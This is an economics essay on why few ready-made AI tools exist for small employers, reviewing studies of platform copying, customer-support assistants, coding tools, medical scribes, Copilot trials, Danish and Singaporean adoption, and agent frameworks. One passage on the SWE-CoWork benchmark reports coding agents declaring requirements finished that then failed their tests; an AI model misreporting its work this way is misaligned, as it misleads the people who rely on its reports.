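Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found in *Competing with Complementors* (2018) that within ten months Amazon had itself begun to sell about 3% of the independent sellers' products they studied on its website. It favoured popular products with high customer ratings and was less likely to sell those that required more effort from the seller. Small sellers who then had to compete with Amazon seemed less keen to expand on the site. But customers paid less for shipping, and demand for the products rose.

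Wen Wen and Feng Zhu found in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019) that the threat of Google entering a market was enough to make developers of competing Android phone apps put less work into improving them and raise their prices. The developers kept innovating, but moved their effort to new apps and to ones that Google didn't threaten. Since many of the threatened apps had similar features, some of the lost work may have been duplication.

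A third study, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018) by Jens Foerderer, Thomas Kude and colleagues, found evidence of the opposite effect. After Google released Google Photos in 2015, photography apps on Android became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update than similar apps in unaffected categories. The researchers attribute this to the attention Google brought to photography apps, which benefited larger developers most.

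These studies concern shops and phone apps, where copying a product is fairly easy. They suggest that a platform's owner most threatens products that have many customers and need little customization. A general writing assistant is therefore vulnerable to competition from model developers. A tool that needs each contractor's price list and past jobs is a much less attractive target, but the customization also makes it expensive to sell. An application maker can therefore have to choose between a market big enough to attract a model developer and one too small to support a business.

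Copying doesn't necessarily harm employers. A contractor that wants a quoting tool doesn't mind who makes it, so copying harms the contractor only if fear of being copied stops anyone from making the tool, or if the copy drives out a better one.

### Why tools that help workers may be scarcer still

The obstacles described so far apply equally to programs that replace the estimator and programs that help the estimator. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that programs that help face additional obstacles. They say there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between the two kinds, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that much of it goes into automation. They accept that tools that complement workers may be less profitable or not yet feasible, but doubt that this is the whole explanation.

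Acemoglu and colleagues base part of their case on employers' incentives. A firm whose workers are hard to replace usually has to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Managers can increase profits by making those workers easier to replace, even if the firm produces less. Suppose a firm creates $100 of value, of which workers get $40 and shareholders $60. If automation cuts the total to $95 but the workers' share to $25, shareholders get $70, a gain of $10. A tool that made the workers more valuable might raise the total but leave shareholders with less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which finds that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the motive to be especially strong where managers are in conflict with a union.

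Developers respond to what employers want to buy. The leading AI companies have also become skilled at making and selling automation, so more automation is their natural next product. Start-ups that hope to sell to those companies, or be bought by them, have reason to build automation too. Many AI researchers also see machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Those who expect such machines within a few years may not think a tool to help electricians is worth building.

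This account plausibly explains why suppliers might build the wrong mix of tools, but it is less convincing on why they build too few. A manager who wants to cut the wage bill would buy a ready-made automated estimator, but the contractor can't get a dependable one either. Some of the causes should also fade with time. Acemoglu and colleagues say that if developers have merely misjudged what customers want, the market should eventually catch up.

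Several of their nine proposals would act on supply:

- Governments could use their purchasing power in health care and education. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the US spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools.
- Agencies could offer prizes for tools that meet a goal, as the American defence research agency DARPA has done, and not write detailed specifications for a chosen supplier.
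- Competition authorities could examine mergers more strictly and stop large firms from pricing below cost to drive out rivals.

Public money can spread a technology. About 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced payments for adopting them and penalties for not doing so, and within a decade nearly all had them. But subsidizing adoption creates buyers without ensuring that the product is good. Prizes leave more room for unexpected designs, but they would mean many publicly funded failures, which Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics would tolerate. Stricter merger rules would protect some application makers from a dominant rival, but they could also discourage investors, who sometimes back a small firm precisely because a larger one may buy it. None of these measures would do much for a tool that helps electricians prepare quotes,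 unless the government is a large customer for electrical work.

Gans objects to the argument's basic premise. He sees a paradox in asking one technology to expand what workers can do and also raise the price of their expertise. Expertise earns a premium partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same capability makes it less scarce. By the same logic, he points out, teaching everyone to read was bad for the few who already could, yet nobody calls universal education anti-worker. He also thinks the effects of technologies are too hard to predict for governments to pick the right technologies. In his view, economists who want to intervene should first identify something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. Without that, he regards the nine proposals as a "laundry list" of things their supporters would like anyway.

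Gans's charge of paradox is too strong, because a new tool can raise demand for a skill faster than it increases the number of people who have it. This is roughly what happened to electricians when network cable was installed in buildings. Gans is also a little unfair about the market failure, since the argument about rents does identify one, but he is right that most of the proposals don't address it. Prizes for better classroom software, for example, would not change a manager's wish to weaken a union.

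Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory comes closer to identifying the unpriced benefit that Gans asks for. An application maker increases the value of the underlying models, and improves them for other application makers, without being paid for either. This is a reasonable argument for supporting applications, but it can't justify favouring tools that help workers, because it applies equally to tools that replace them.

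### Where the money has gone

Sales figures show that suppliers have been active. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, about $19 billion of it on applications. The total was about three times as much as in 2024. In the firm's survey of American decision-makers, companies bought 76% of their AI tools and built the rest, whereas a year earlier they had built almost half.

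Many of the figures on this industry come from investors, who gain if others believe it is thriving. Menlo, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic and in companies that make applications. Start-ups usually announce "annualised" revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and they do so when the figure is high. Application makers also pay a good deal of their revenue to model developers, so revenue is not a good measure of their profit. Even so, the totals would have to be wildly wrong for the industry not to exist.

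The breakdown of companies' spending is more informative than the total. Menlo estimated that they spent over $7 billion on general assistants, about $4 billion on coding tools and about $3.5 billion on tools for particular industries. Health care accounted for some $1.5 billion of the industry-specific spending, leaving roughly $2 billion for every other industry combined. By comparison, American businesses invested $334.6 billion in prepackaged software in 2024, although the two figures measure somewhat different things.

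The best-known successful suppliers sell to programmers and wealthy professions. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion and that it had raised $2.3 billion. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that this revenue had doubled to $2 billion. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in August 2025.

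Coding is a useful test of the possible reasons for the shortage because only some of them apply to it. The market is large, the people who make coding tools use them all day and so know what customers need, and customers can easily judge the results. But models have improved at coding faster than at almost anything else, and the leading model developers sell their own coding tools. If changing models and fear of copying were enough to keep suppliers away, suppliers should have avoided coding first. Instead, investors put billions into it. Small markets, knowledge that only customers have, and the difficulty of judging quality are therefore more likely to explain why the contractor can't buy the tools, and a better model alone doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

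## What happened where ready-made tools became available?

If a shortage of tools is holding AI back, employers who can buy a good one should adopt it, and their staff should get more done. Either result can occur without the other. An office may buy 500 licences and produce no more than before, and a tool that doubles one specialist's output may never spread beyond a few firms.

Saving time also doesn't necessarily increase output. A clerk who finishes the day's letters half an hour early may write more letters, switch to more useful work, or do little with the extra time.

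### Customer support

In the best-known study of a packaged AI tool, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that was introducing an assistant from an outside supplier. While an agent chatted with a customer, the assistant suggested replies and found relevant documents, and the agent decided what to send. The company gave the assistant to one group at a time, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

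According to the summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on software management, adds that customers' mood improved and fewer agents quit, but the assistant did little for the most skilled agents.

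The 14% gain is a gain in output, because each resolved issue is a unit of the company's work. If all 5,179 agents worked 14% faster, the company could handle the same number of issues with about 640 fewer agents, and the savings would pay for a lot of customization. The supplier had trained the assistant on the company's own past chats, so the tool was customized for the company, although the agents received it ready-made. The same increase in speed would save a contractor's office manager about five hours a week, and the contractor has no archive of chats to train on.

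Most of that roll-out took place in 2020 and 2021, on models far weaker than today's. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI assistant helped agents diagnose the problem and propose a solution at the start of a chat. Agents replied and moved the conversation along faster, even in later stages, when they no longer had the assistant's help. Customers wrote less, but agents did not spend detectably less time typing. The assistant had almost no effect on how likely customers were to leave a rating, which reveals little about whether they were happier with the chat.

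### Programming

Programmers have taken up AI tools faster than almost anyone else. In 2025, 90% of respondents to DORA, Google's yearly survey of people who build software, said they used AI at work. The tools' effect on output has been much harder to measure than their adoption.

Early trials of coding tools were encouraging. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot substantially cut the time needed for a set task. It also summarises field studies by Cui and colleagues, who found gains that depended heavily on context. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task similar to their usual work. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the range of uncertainty was wide. Engineers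 who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI, whereas in customer support beginners had gained most.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large, well-known projects. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them faster.

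METR attributed the slowdown partly to the time developers spent reviewing and correcting suggestions. That fits the rule about checking time, since people who know a project well do its tasks quickly and have less to gain from a draft they must check. The finding also weakens studies that rely on users' estimates of the time they saved, because if 16 experts could be wrong about whether a tool helped them at all, thousands of office workers may be too.

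The tools tested in the 2025 trial are now out of date. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that METR warned of selection effects and called its results for the new recruits "very weak evidence". Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, which shows how widely the tools had spread. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore probably missing, and the true speed-up may have been larger.

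Faster programmers don't necessarily make a company faster. *Vibe Coding* describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster than output. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about these problems, and its data don't come from a randomised comparison.

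"Several times faster" also does not mean that developers lose more time than they save. Suppose a developer spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week fixing bugs and the other 36 on new work. If AI cuts the time for new work by 10% and raises the time for bugs by 50%, the developer saves 3.6 hours, loses 2, and ends up 1.6 hours ahead. If the developer instead starts with 10 hours of bug fixing and 30 of new work, the same percentages save 3 hours and add 5, which leaves the developer 2 hours behind. To find out which case applies, a manager has to count finished, working features, because the amount of code will rise in both.

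### Writing up consultations

Writing medical notes seems like an ideal job for a ready-made tool. Nearly every doctor does it, most dislike it, and they can check a draft quickly because they were in the room. Products called ambient scribes record the doctor's conversation with the patient, with permission, and draft the note for the medical record.

Large health systems adopted AI scribes quickly. In 2024 Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, offered one to doctors across its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Its doctors' group in Northern California later estimated that scribes had saved 15,791 hours over about 2.6 million visits. This is the buyer's own figure, and it works out to about 22 seconds a visit.

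Randomised trials have also found modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a two-month trial that assigned 238 doctors at UCLA's health system to one of two commercial scribes or to neither. Doctors with Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on each note than doctors without a scribe. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no statistically significant amount of time. Both groups used their scribe for only about a third of visits. A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, found less burnout among clinicians who had a scribe.

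Two tools for the same job gave different results in the same clinics, so the number of products on sale is a poor guide to what employers can get from them. A tool may also help without raising output. A doctor who spends less of the evening on notes may see the same number of patients the next day, but a hospital that struggles to keep doctors could still reasonably pay for the time saved.

### Assistants inside office software

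Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made tool that works inside the email, document and meeting programs millions of employees already use. It can draw on their files without anyone writing code, but it isn't designed around any one firm's way of pricing a job or approving an invoice.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft's Copilot on 7,137 workers at 66 firms, choosing at random who got access. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work. One explanation is that employees can speed up email on their own, but changing how a team divides its work takes everyone's agreement.

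The British government tried Copilot with 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. METR's trial gives good reason to distrust such self-reports. The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate evaluation with 1,000 licences. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. In the observed tasks, people with Copilot produced slides faster but less accurately, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well.

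These results are mixed but compatible. Copilot spread easily and saved some time on writing and email, but nobody has shown that the saved time led to more finished work. All three studies tested versions from 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than current ones.

### What Danish employers got from chatbots

The most complete evidence on chatbots at work comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seem likely to affect, including accounting, office clerical work, teaching and software development.

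Employers differed in whether they encouraged staff to use chatbots, trained them, or bought an enterprise chatbot, meaning a version for the whole organisation. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupation:

| What the employer had done | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Bought an enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
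| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Buying the product alone was associated with the smallest increase. Where employers provided a chatbot or training but didn't encourage its use, users also reported smaller benefits, perhaps because those employers mainly wanted to prevent misuse. Where employers provided a chatbot, training and encouragement, 28% of workers used a chatbot every day and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard present these patterns as descriptive. Employers may encourage chatbot use because their staff are already keen, though the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for firms' size, age and productivity, and for workers' tasks.

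A manager's encouragement costs almost nothing, yet it was associated with more use than buying an enterprise chatbot was. This is some evidence against the view that tools are the main thing missing. But an enterprise chatbot is mostly a more secure version of something workers could already open in a browser. The comparison shows that better packaging adds little to a chatbot, but it doesn't show what would happen if the employer bought a tool that could do a whole job.

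Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for workers who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't changed how many people they employed either. But a firm can produce more without paying its staff more, and the researchers' data on firms' finances stopped in 2022, so they couldn't check directly whether productivity had risen.

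Their evidence on new tasks is more relevant to the lack of ready-made tools. Most users (85%) put some of the time they saved into other tasks. Some also took on entirely new work because of chatbots, about 8% of users where the employer had done nothing and about 18% where it was active. Roughly a quarter of the new AI-related work was fitting chatbots into the workplace, and another 35% was checking their output and dealing with ethics and compliance. Software developers, for instance, gave coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects. Some of this work would be necessary with any tool, but thousands of Danish workplaces were also each doing work that a supplier of finished applications would otherwise do once for many customers.

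### Small firms in Singapore

Singapore has tested ready-made tools for small firms more directly than any other country. Its SMEs Go Digital programme began in 2017 and gives small firms a list of products approved in advance by IMDA, the government agency that oversees the digital economy. By October 2025 the list had over 300 products in 64 categories, and about 30% of them had AI features, according to Tan's *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at SMEs Go Digital Day* (2025). Crowdfund Insider's *DBS, Singapore Agencies Expand GenAI Programme to Support SME Digital Transformation* (2026) reports that eligible firms can get grants for up to half of the qualifying costs of approved AI tools.

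The programme deals with two of the obstacles between suppliers and small customers. Firms had told the government that they couldn't tell which products were tried and tested, which suited them, or which suppliers to trust. Approval gives them some assurance, and an online adviser matches products to a firm's problems. The grant lowers the price firms pay. If an invoice checker saved the electrical contractor $5,760 a year but cost $8,000, the contractor would be right to refuse it unless the public paid half. The country would still be spending $8,000 to save $5,760, so such a grant makes sense only if it helps suppliers reach a scale at which the price falls.

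Lau (2026) explains in *Opening Address by MOS Jasmin Lau* that the aim is to let small firms buy business tools off the shelf and use them without treating AI as a specialist subject. Her example is a security company whose new personnel system draws up staff schedules and records attendance by facial recognition. The system reportedly cut time spent on personnel work by 70%, a figure that seems to come from the company itself.

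AI use among small firms did rise quickly. IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025) puts it at 4.2% in 2023 and 14.5% in 2024. Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026) gives the latest official figures:

| | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms using AI | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Large firms using AI | 62.5% | 70.4% |

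The gap between large and small firms barely narrowed, from 48 percentage points to 47. AI use also rose steeply in countries without such a programme. The approved tools do not seem to have driven the first jump, to about 15%. Tan, a minister in the department responsible, told an audience of small firms that it came from the smallest businesses starting out with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which are general assistants, and Midjourney, which makes images.

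By May 2026, over 14,000 small and medium-sized firms in Singapore had adopted approved products for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity or linking their systems, according to *Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the ATxEnterprise 2026 Opening Ceremony* (Tan, 2026). The country has more than 300,000 such firms, and not all of the 14,000 chose an AI product.

Small firms could buy ready-made AI tools at a discount, but it would be hasty to conclude that most preferred a chatbot. In 2024, 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI, but 97% used at least one digital product designed for their industry, so they don't object to packaged software. Many of the approved AI products also seem to be familiar programs with an added feature, such as a payroll system that now predicts staff shortages. A firm may use such a feature without thinking of it as AI, or may not need it. Even with 300 products on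 the list, a particular business may not find one it would pay for.

A survey by a Singapore business chamber found much wider adoption, at 77% of small and medium-sized firms. Low (2026) adds in *Speech by Senior Minister of State Low Yen Ling* that 45% had started with off-the-shelf tools. The chamber's respondents may be keener on AI than other firms, and its question may have been worded more loosely, so the official figure of 23.4% is safer for comparing large firms with small ones.

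### Did Singapore's firms produce more?

IMDA's study of its own programme found that firms that adopted products from its industry plans had 12.2% higher revenue and employed 4.3% more people than firms that didn't (Chakraborty, 2026, *Use of sector-specific road maps linked to higher revenue, tech adoption rate*). Revenue was 6.9% higher in the year of adoption and 17% higher after three or more years, and firms with several products gained more than firms with one. Local workers' wages were 3% higher.

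The products include all kinds of digital tools, so the figures describe packaged software in general more than AI. They support the case for ready-made tools only if the software caused the growth. The growth may instead have led firms to buy the software, since a firm that is winning customers has more reason to buy a new ordering system and more money to pay for it. A gain that builds up over three years could come from staff learning to use the software, or from better managers who would have expanded the business anyway.

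Higher revenue may not mean higher productivity. In *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), Sarah Liu, an economist at IMDA, compared firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. One year after adoption, revenue was up 16% and employment 8%, according to NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026). Yet neither profit nor value added per worker, a standard measure of productivity, rose significantly within four years. Revenue can grow without increasing profit or value added per worker if a firm spends the extra money on materials, software and staff.

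Liu counted a firm as an AI user if it had advertised jobs that required AI skills. By 2024, 1,555 firms, or 8% of those in the data, had done so. She notes that this measure probably misses firms that rely on off-the-shelf tools. Her results therefore describe companies that were building up their own AI skills. They are consistent with in-house work being expensive and slow to pay off, but they can't show whether a bought tool pays off sooner. The Singapore government's claim that small firms using AI products cut costs by an average of 52% in 2024 doesn't answer that question either, because Tan's speech doesn't specify which costs or how they were measured.

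### Tools for electricians, patent examiners and couriers

Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers is the closest of these examples to what the contractor needs. Before it existed, engineers with graduate degrees wrote the maintenance reports themselves from factories' sensor data and requests for help, then translated them for the client. The assistant reportedly halved the time a report takes, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't say who measured this or how, and the figure may well be Schneider's own. It also covers only the writing of reports, so it doesn't show that repairs take half as long. They give no figures for how many faults electricians now find or how many electricians use the tool.

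The available figures for the US patent office cover how much examiners use its AI search tools, but not the examiners' output. Examiners have to find out whether somebody has already described an invention, which can mean spending a whole day sifting through thousands of documents. In 2021 the office began adding AI to its search software. One feature, which it developed with the contractor Accenture Federal Services, looks for documents similar to one the examiner has found relevant, even if they use different words. It returns results in seconds, while the previous search tool took hours.

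By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features, according to the patent office. That is impressive for a voluntary change in how specialists work, but the figure includes anyone who tried a feature once. Acemoglu and colleagues think examiners are now better at finding earlier inventions. Confirming this would require knowing whether the office now grants fewer patents that a court later throws out, which the usage figure doesn't measure.

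There is better evidence for a much simpler tool. Food couriers in China often have to phone the customer to get into a building, which is hard for couriers with impaired hearing. Hearing-impaired couriers completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than other couriers with similar experience. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform gave its app a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues, who found that the tool closed the gap in reviews and that hearing-impaired couriers then outperformed the others, in line with their greater experience.

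The couriers' tool worked so well because it removed the one obstacle to a job they were otherwise good at. The platform already had the app, the addresses and a record of every delivery, so the tool was easy to fit to the work and anyone could see whether it helped.

### Would the same thing happen elsewhere?

Suppliers with limited budgets had good reason to start with support agents, programmers and doctors. These workers all produce a lot of text, their employers already keep it in software, and the person using the tool can usually spot a mistake before it does harm. Results from these jobs will therefore look better than those from the jobs suppliers left for later.

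The effect can be large. Suppose AI tools would save 20% of the time in two kinds of work, 10% in three others and nothing in another five. If a supplier starts with the two kinds where tools save the most, its first customers will save 20%. The average over all ten is 7%, so applying the first customers' results to the whole economy would overstate the benefit almost threefold.

But a job can also lack a tool for reasons unrelated to how hard the job is. Suppliers may not make a good quoting tool for electricians because contractors are expensive to reach, or because the useful records sit in each firm's files. Such a tool might still save an estimator as much time as the support assistant saved a new agent. The couriers' chatbot required someone at the platform to notice the problem, but not a better model, since its speech technology had been on ordinary phones for over a decade. Cases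 like this suggest that some of the work without tools would benefit just as much from them, though we can't tell from one striking success how many others there are.

Employers also choose for themselves whether to adopt a tool, and the first to buy are often those with tidy records and a manager who wants it to work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that observable characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers of workers in the same occupation encouraged chatbot use. They also cite Dillon and colleagues' finding that the firm someone worked for strongly influenced whether they took up a randomly offered Copilot licence. Researchers therefore can't easily adjust for most of the differences between keen and reluctant employers, because ordinary business statistics don't record them.

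Offering tools at random to firms in trades that have few tools would get around much of this. Half of a group of contractors could receive a good quoting tool, already connected to their wholesaler's prices, while the other half waited a year. Researchers would compare how many quotes each firm sent, how many jobs it won and whether it made money on them. Singapore already approves tools and pays part of their cost, so it could run such a trial by drawing lots among the firms that apply for its grants.

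## Do agents and agent frameworks make these tools cheap to build, or unnecessary?

A contractor that can't buy a good quoting tool might still get one made. A coding agent, which writes and tests software from a plain description, could build it for much less than a team of programmers would charge. Or the contractor might not need the tool, because a general agent could use a computer to prepare quotes as an employee would. Acemoglu told Cowen that agents might make applications easier to produce, but he is more doubtful about agents that take over whole jobs.

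### How an agent works

A model only produces text, so programmers turn it into an agent by putting it inside ordinary software that can act on that text. Suppose the contractor's agent has to check an invoice. The software sends the model the goal, the firm's rules and a list of tools it may call, such as one that finds an order. The model generates a short plan and a call to the order tool. The software looks up the order in the accounting package and adds the result to the text. The model processes the result and generates a call for the delivery note, which is also needed for the check. This loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished, the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost, or a person has to step in.

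Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer whom Willison quotes, defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software around the model. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* points out that the harness is traditional software, which its makers can improve in small steps, sometimes several times a day, while new models come out months apart.

Programmers don't have to write the harness from scratch. An agent framework such as LangChain or CrewAI supplies the loop, a memory of earlier steps, and logging. Connector standards handle the links to other programs. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted. It sets one format for programs to list what they offer and for agents to request it. Connecting 10 agents to 20 business programs can take 200 separate links without a shared format, but with one it takes 30 adapters,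 one for each agent and program. Programmers can also reuse what Anthropic calls skills, which are folders of written instructions, examples and small programs that an agent opens when a task requires them.

The invoice checker needed nine things besides a model, and agents and their software help with all of them to some degree:

| Component | What agents and their software supply | What the contractor still has to do |
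|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Searches of the inbox and shared files | Scan delivery notes and write down discounts |
| Instructions and examples | A standard way to store and reuse them | Decide the rules and settle the awkward cases |
| Links to other software | Connectors for common packages, and control of the screen for the rest | Set up accounts and deal with programs that have no connector |
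| Permissions | Read-only access and pauses for approval | Decide who may approve what |
| Test set | Software that runs the tests and keeps the scores | Find past invoices and confirm the right answers |
| Checks on output | Code for the arithmetic checks | Say which errors matter |
| Correction screen | Code for the screen | Correct the errors |
| Monitoring | A log of every step | Have somebody read it and check a sample |
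| Repairs after a model changes | Repeat tests and proposed fixes | Judge whether the fix worked |

The last column is mostly facts and decisions that only the contractor's staff can provide. An agent might still shorten it by reading two years of emails and invoices and proposing rules for the office manager to confirm.

### How companies have built agents so far

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, both carried out between April and November 2025. Its main results use the 20 interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in regular use or in a pilot.

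Most of these agents had little freedom. Sixty-eight per cent ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of work in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get approval from insurers, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed the medical need, then identified risks. It could choose how to do each part but couldn't skip or add one.

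People did most of the checking. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human reviewers and 52% had a model grade the output, often alongside a person. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers and instead judged their agents by user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

In the survey, 61% used a framework, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own code, and two had dropped a framework before putting their agents into service. The teams explained that the basic loop is easy to write, that frameworks fitted poorly with their own data and systems, and that some companies' security rules banned outside libraries. So a framework seems to save programmers the easiest part of the job. One team wrote its own coordinating software to cope with its clients' different systems. Another couldn't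 use a standard test because every client had its own tools and style of dialogue.

Pan and colleagues found their teams through professional contacts and their survey respondents mainly through events, courses and social media. They studied agents that had reached users, so firms that tried and gave up are missing. The agents used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, so the 10-step limit shows what careful builders would allow then and is little guide to how long an agent can keep going now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its newest model, advertises engineering work that runs for days. But a model that can work for longer doesn't remove the trouble with clients' systems, and better models can even add to the work. One team had to keep an old model running alongside a new one because the new one broke an agent's routine.

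### If a coding agent writes the tool

An index of American software companies lost about a quarter of its value in the first three months of 2026, as many investors came to fear that companies would soon write their own software. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that this fear is exaggerated for most business software, because writing a program is usually the smaller part of its cost. By a common rule of thumb, 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost goes on running, maintaining, changing and retiring it.

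If a tool costs $100 over its lifetime, with 70% of that coming after development, a coding agent that cuts the development cost by 90% reduces the total to $73. If the agent also cuts the later costs by 30%, the total falls to $52. That is a large saving, but much smaller than one would expect from the demonstrations.

The rule of thumb comes from books and papers published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance, and the paper adds no new data. The share could be quite different for a small tool that an agent wrote and repairs. Someone would still have to decide what to change when the business changes, confirm that a fix works and answer for the errors. The paper also argues that a firm needs a minimum of in-house skill before building makes sense at any price. Agents are probably lowering that minimum, since an office manager can now describe a program and get one that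 runs, but it is harder to tell whether the program is safe to connect to the accounts.

Suppliers can use coding agents too, so the contractor shouldn't compare a cheap new build with products developed without them. According to the paper, established suppliers are likely to spend their savings on more features rather than lower prices. The contractor may benefit more from new suppliers. If a quoting tool for electricians once needed 500 customers to cover its development costs and now needs 50, a new supplier may enter a market that used to look too small.

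Whether agents help more with building or with fitting makes a big difference under the earlier rule, that a buyer's share of the development cost plus the cost of fitting must be less than the saving. The invoice checker would save the contractor $5,760 a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing and maintaining it costs $100,000 a year and fitting it to one firm costs $6,000:

| What agents cut | Yearly cost to each of 50 buyers | Yearly cost to a firm that builds alone |
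|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8,000 | $106,000 |
| 90% of development and maintenance | $6,200 | $16,000 |
| Half of the fitting | $5,000 | $103,000 |
| Both | $3,200 | $13,000 |

Halving the cost of fitting makes the tool worth buying, but cutting the shared cost by 90% does not. Building a tool for just one firm isn't worth the cost in any row. A firm that builds only for itself can leave out a lot, such as support for other accounting packages, so its building cost might start well below $100,000. But it would still have to keep the yearly cost under $5,760, which at $30 an hour covers less than four hours of work a week, with nothing left for model fees.

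Agents clearly reduce the cost of writing code, but the evidence that they reduce the cost of fitting a tool to a customer is weaker. Fitting is largely a matter of finding out what the customer wants, and *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested coding agents on that. Each of 101 assignments put an agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent started with a brief handover note and had to discover the requirements by asking people and reading records. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests of the new features but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

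Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The agents often failed to return to a question that somebody had put off, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. When Xuan gave two of the models every requirement at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

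A quoting tool for one contractor is a smaller job than most changes to an established program, so agents would probably do better at it. The pattern is still a problem for a buyer who can't read code, because a tool that is two-thirds right but reported as finished may take more of the office manager's time than having no tool.

Dan Shipper's company, Every, is about as well placed to build its own software as any firm of its size. It has almost 30 people, uses coding agents in everything from design to customer service, and tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before their release. Shipper writes in *After Automation* that Every has not replaced the software it rents with programs written by AI, and that it still hires people for customer service. This is one firm's account, and Every may keep its subscriptions because they are cheap. But if the cost of writing code were the main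 reason small firms buy software, Every should have been among the first to stop buying it.

### An agent with a login

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the boldest version of the hope that agents will make these tools unnecessary. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", possibly by 2027. Fitting weaker models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, but a drop-in worker would join like a new employee, with a login, the company's documents and access to its chat channels, and would use the same programs as the staff. Aschenbrenner thought AI's economic effect could increase suddenly, because such workers might arrive before firms had finished building tools around the weaker models.

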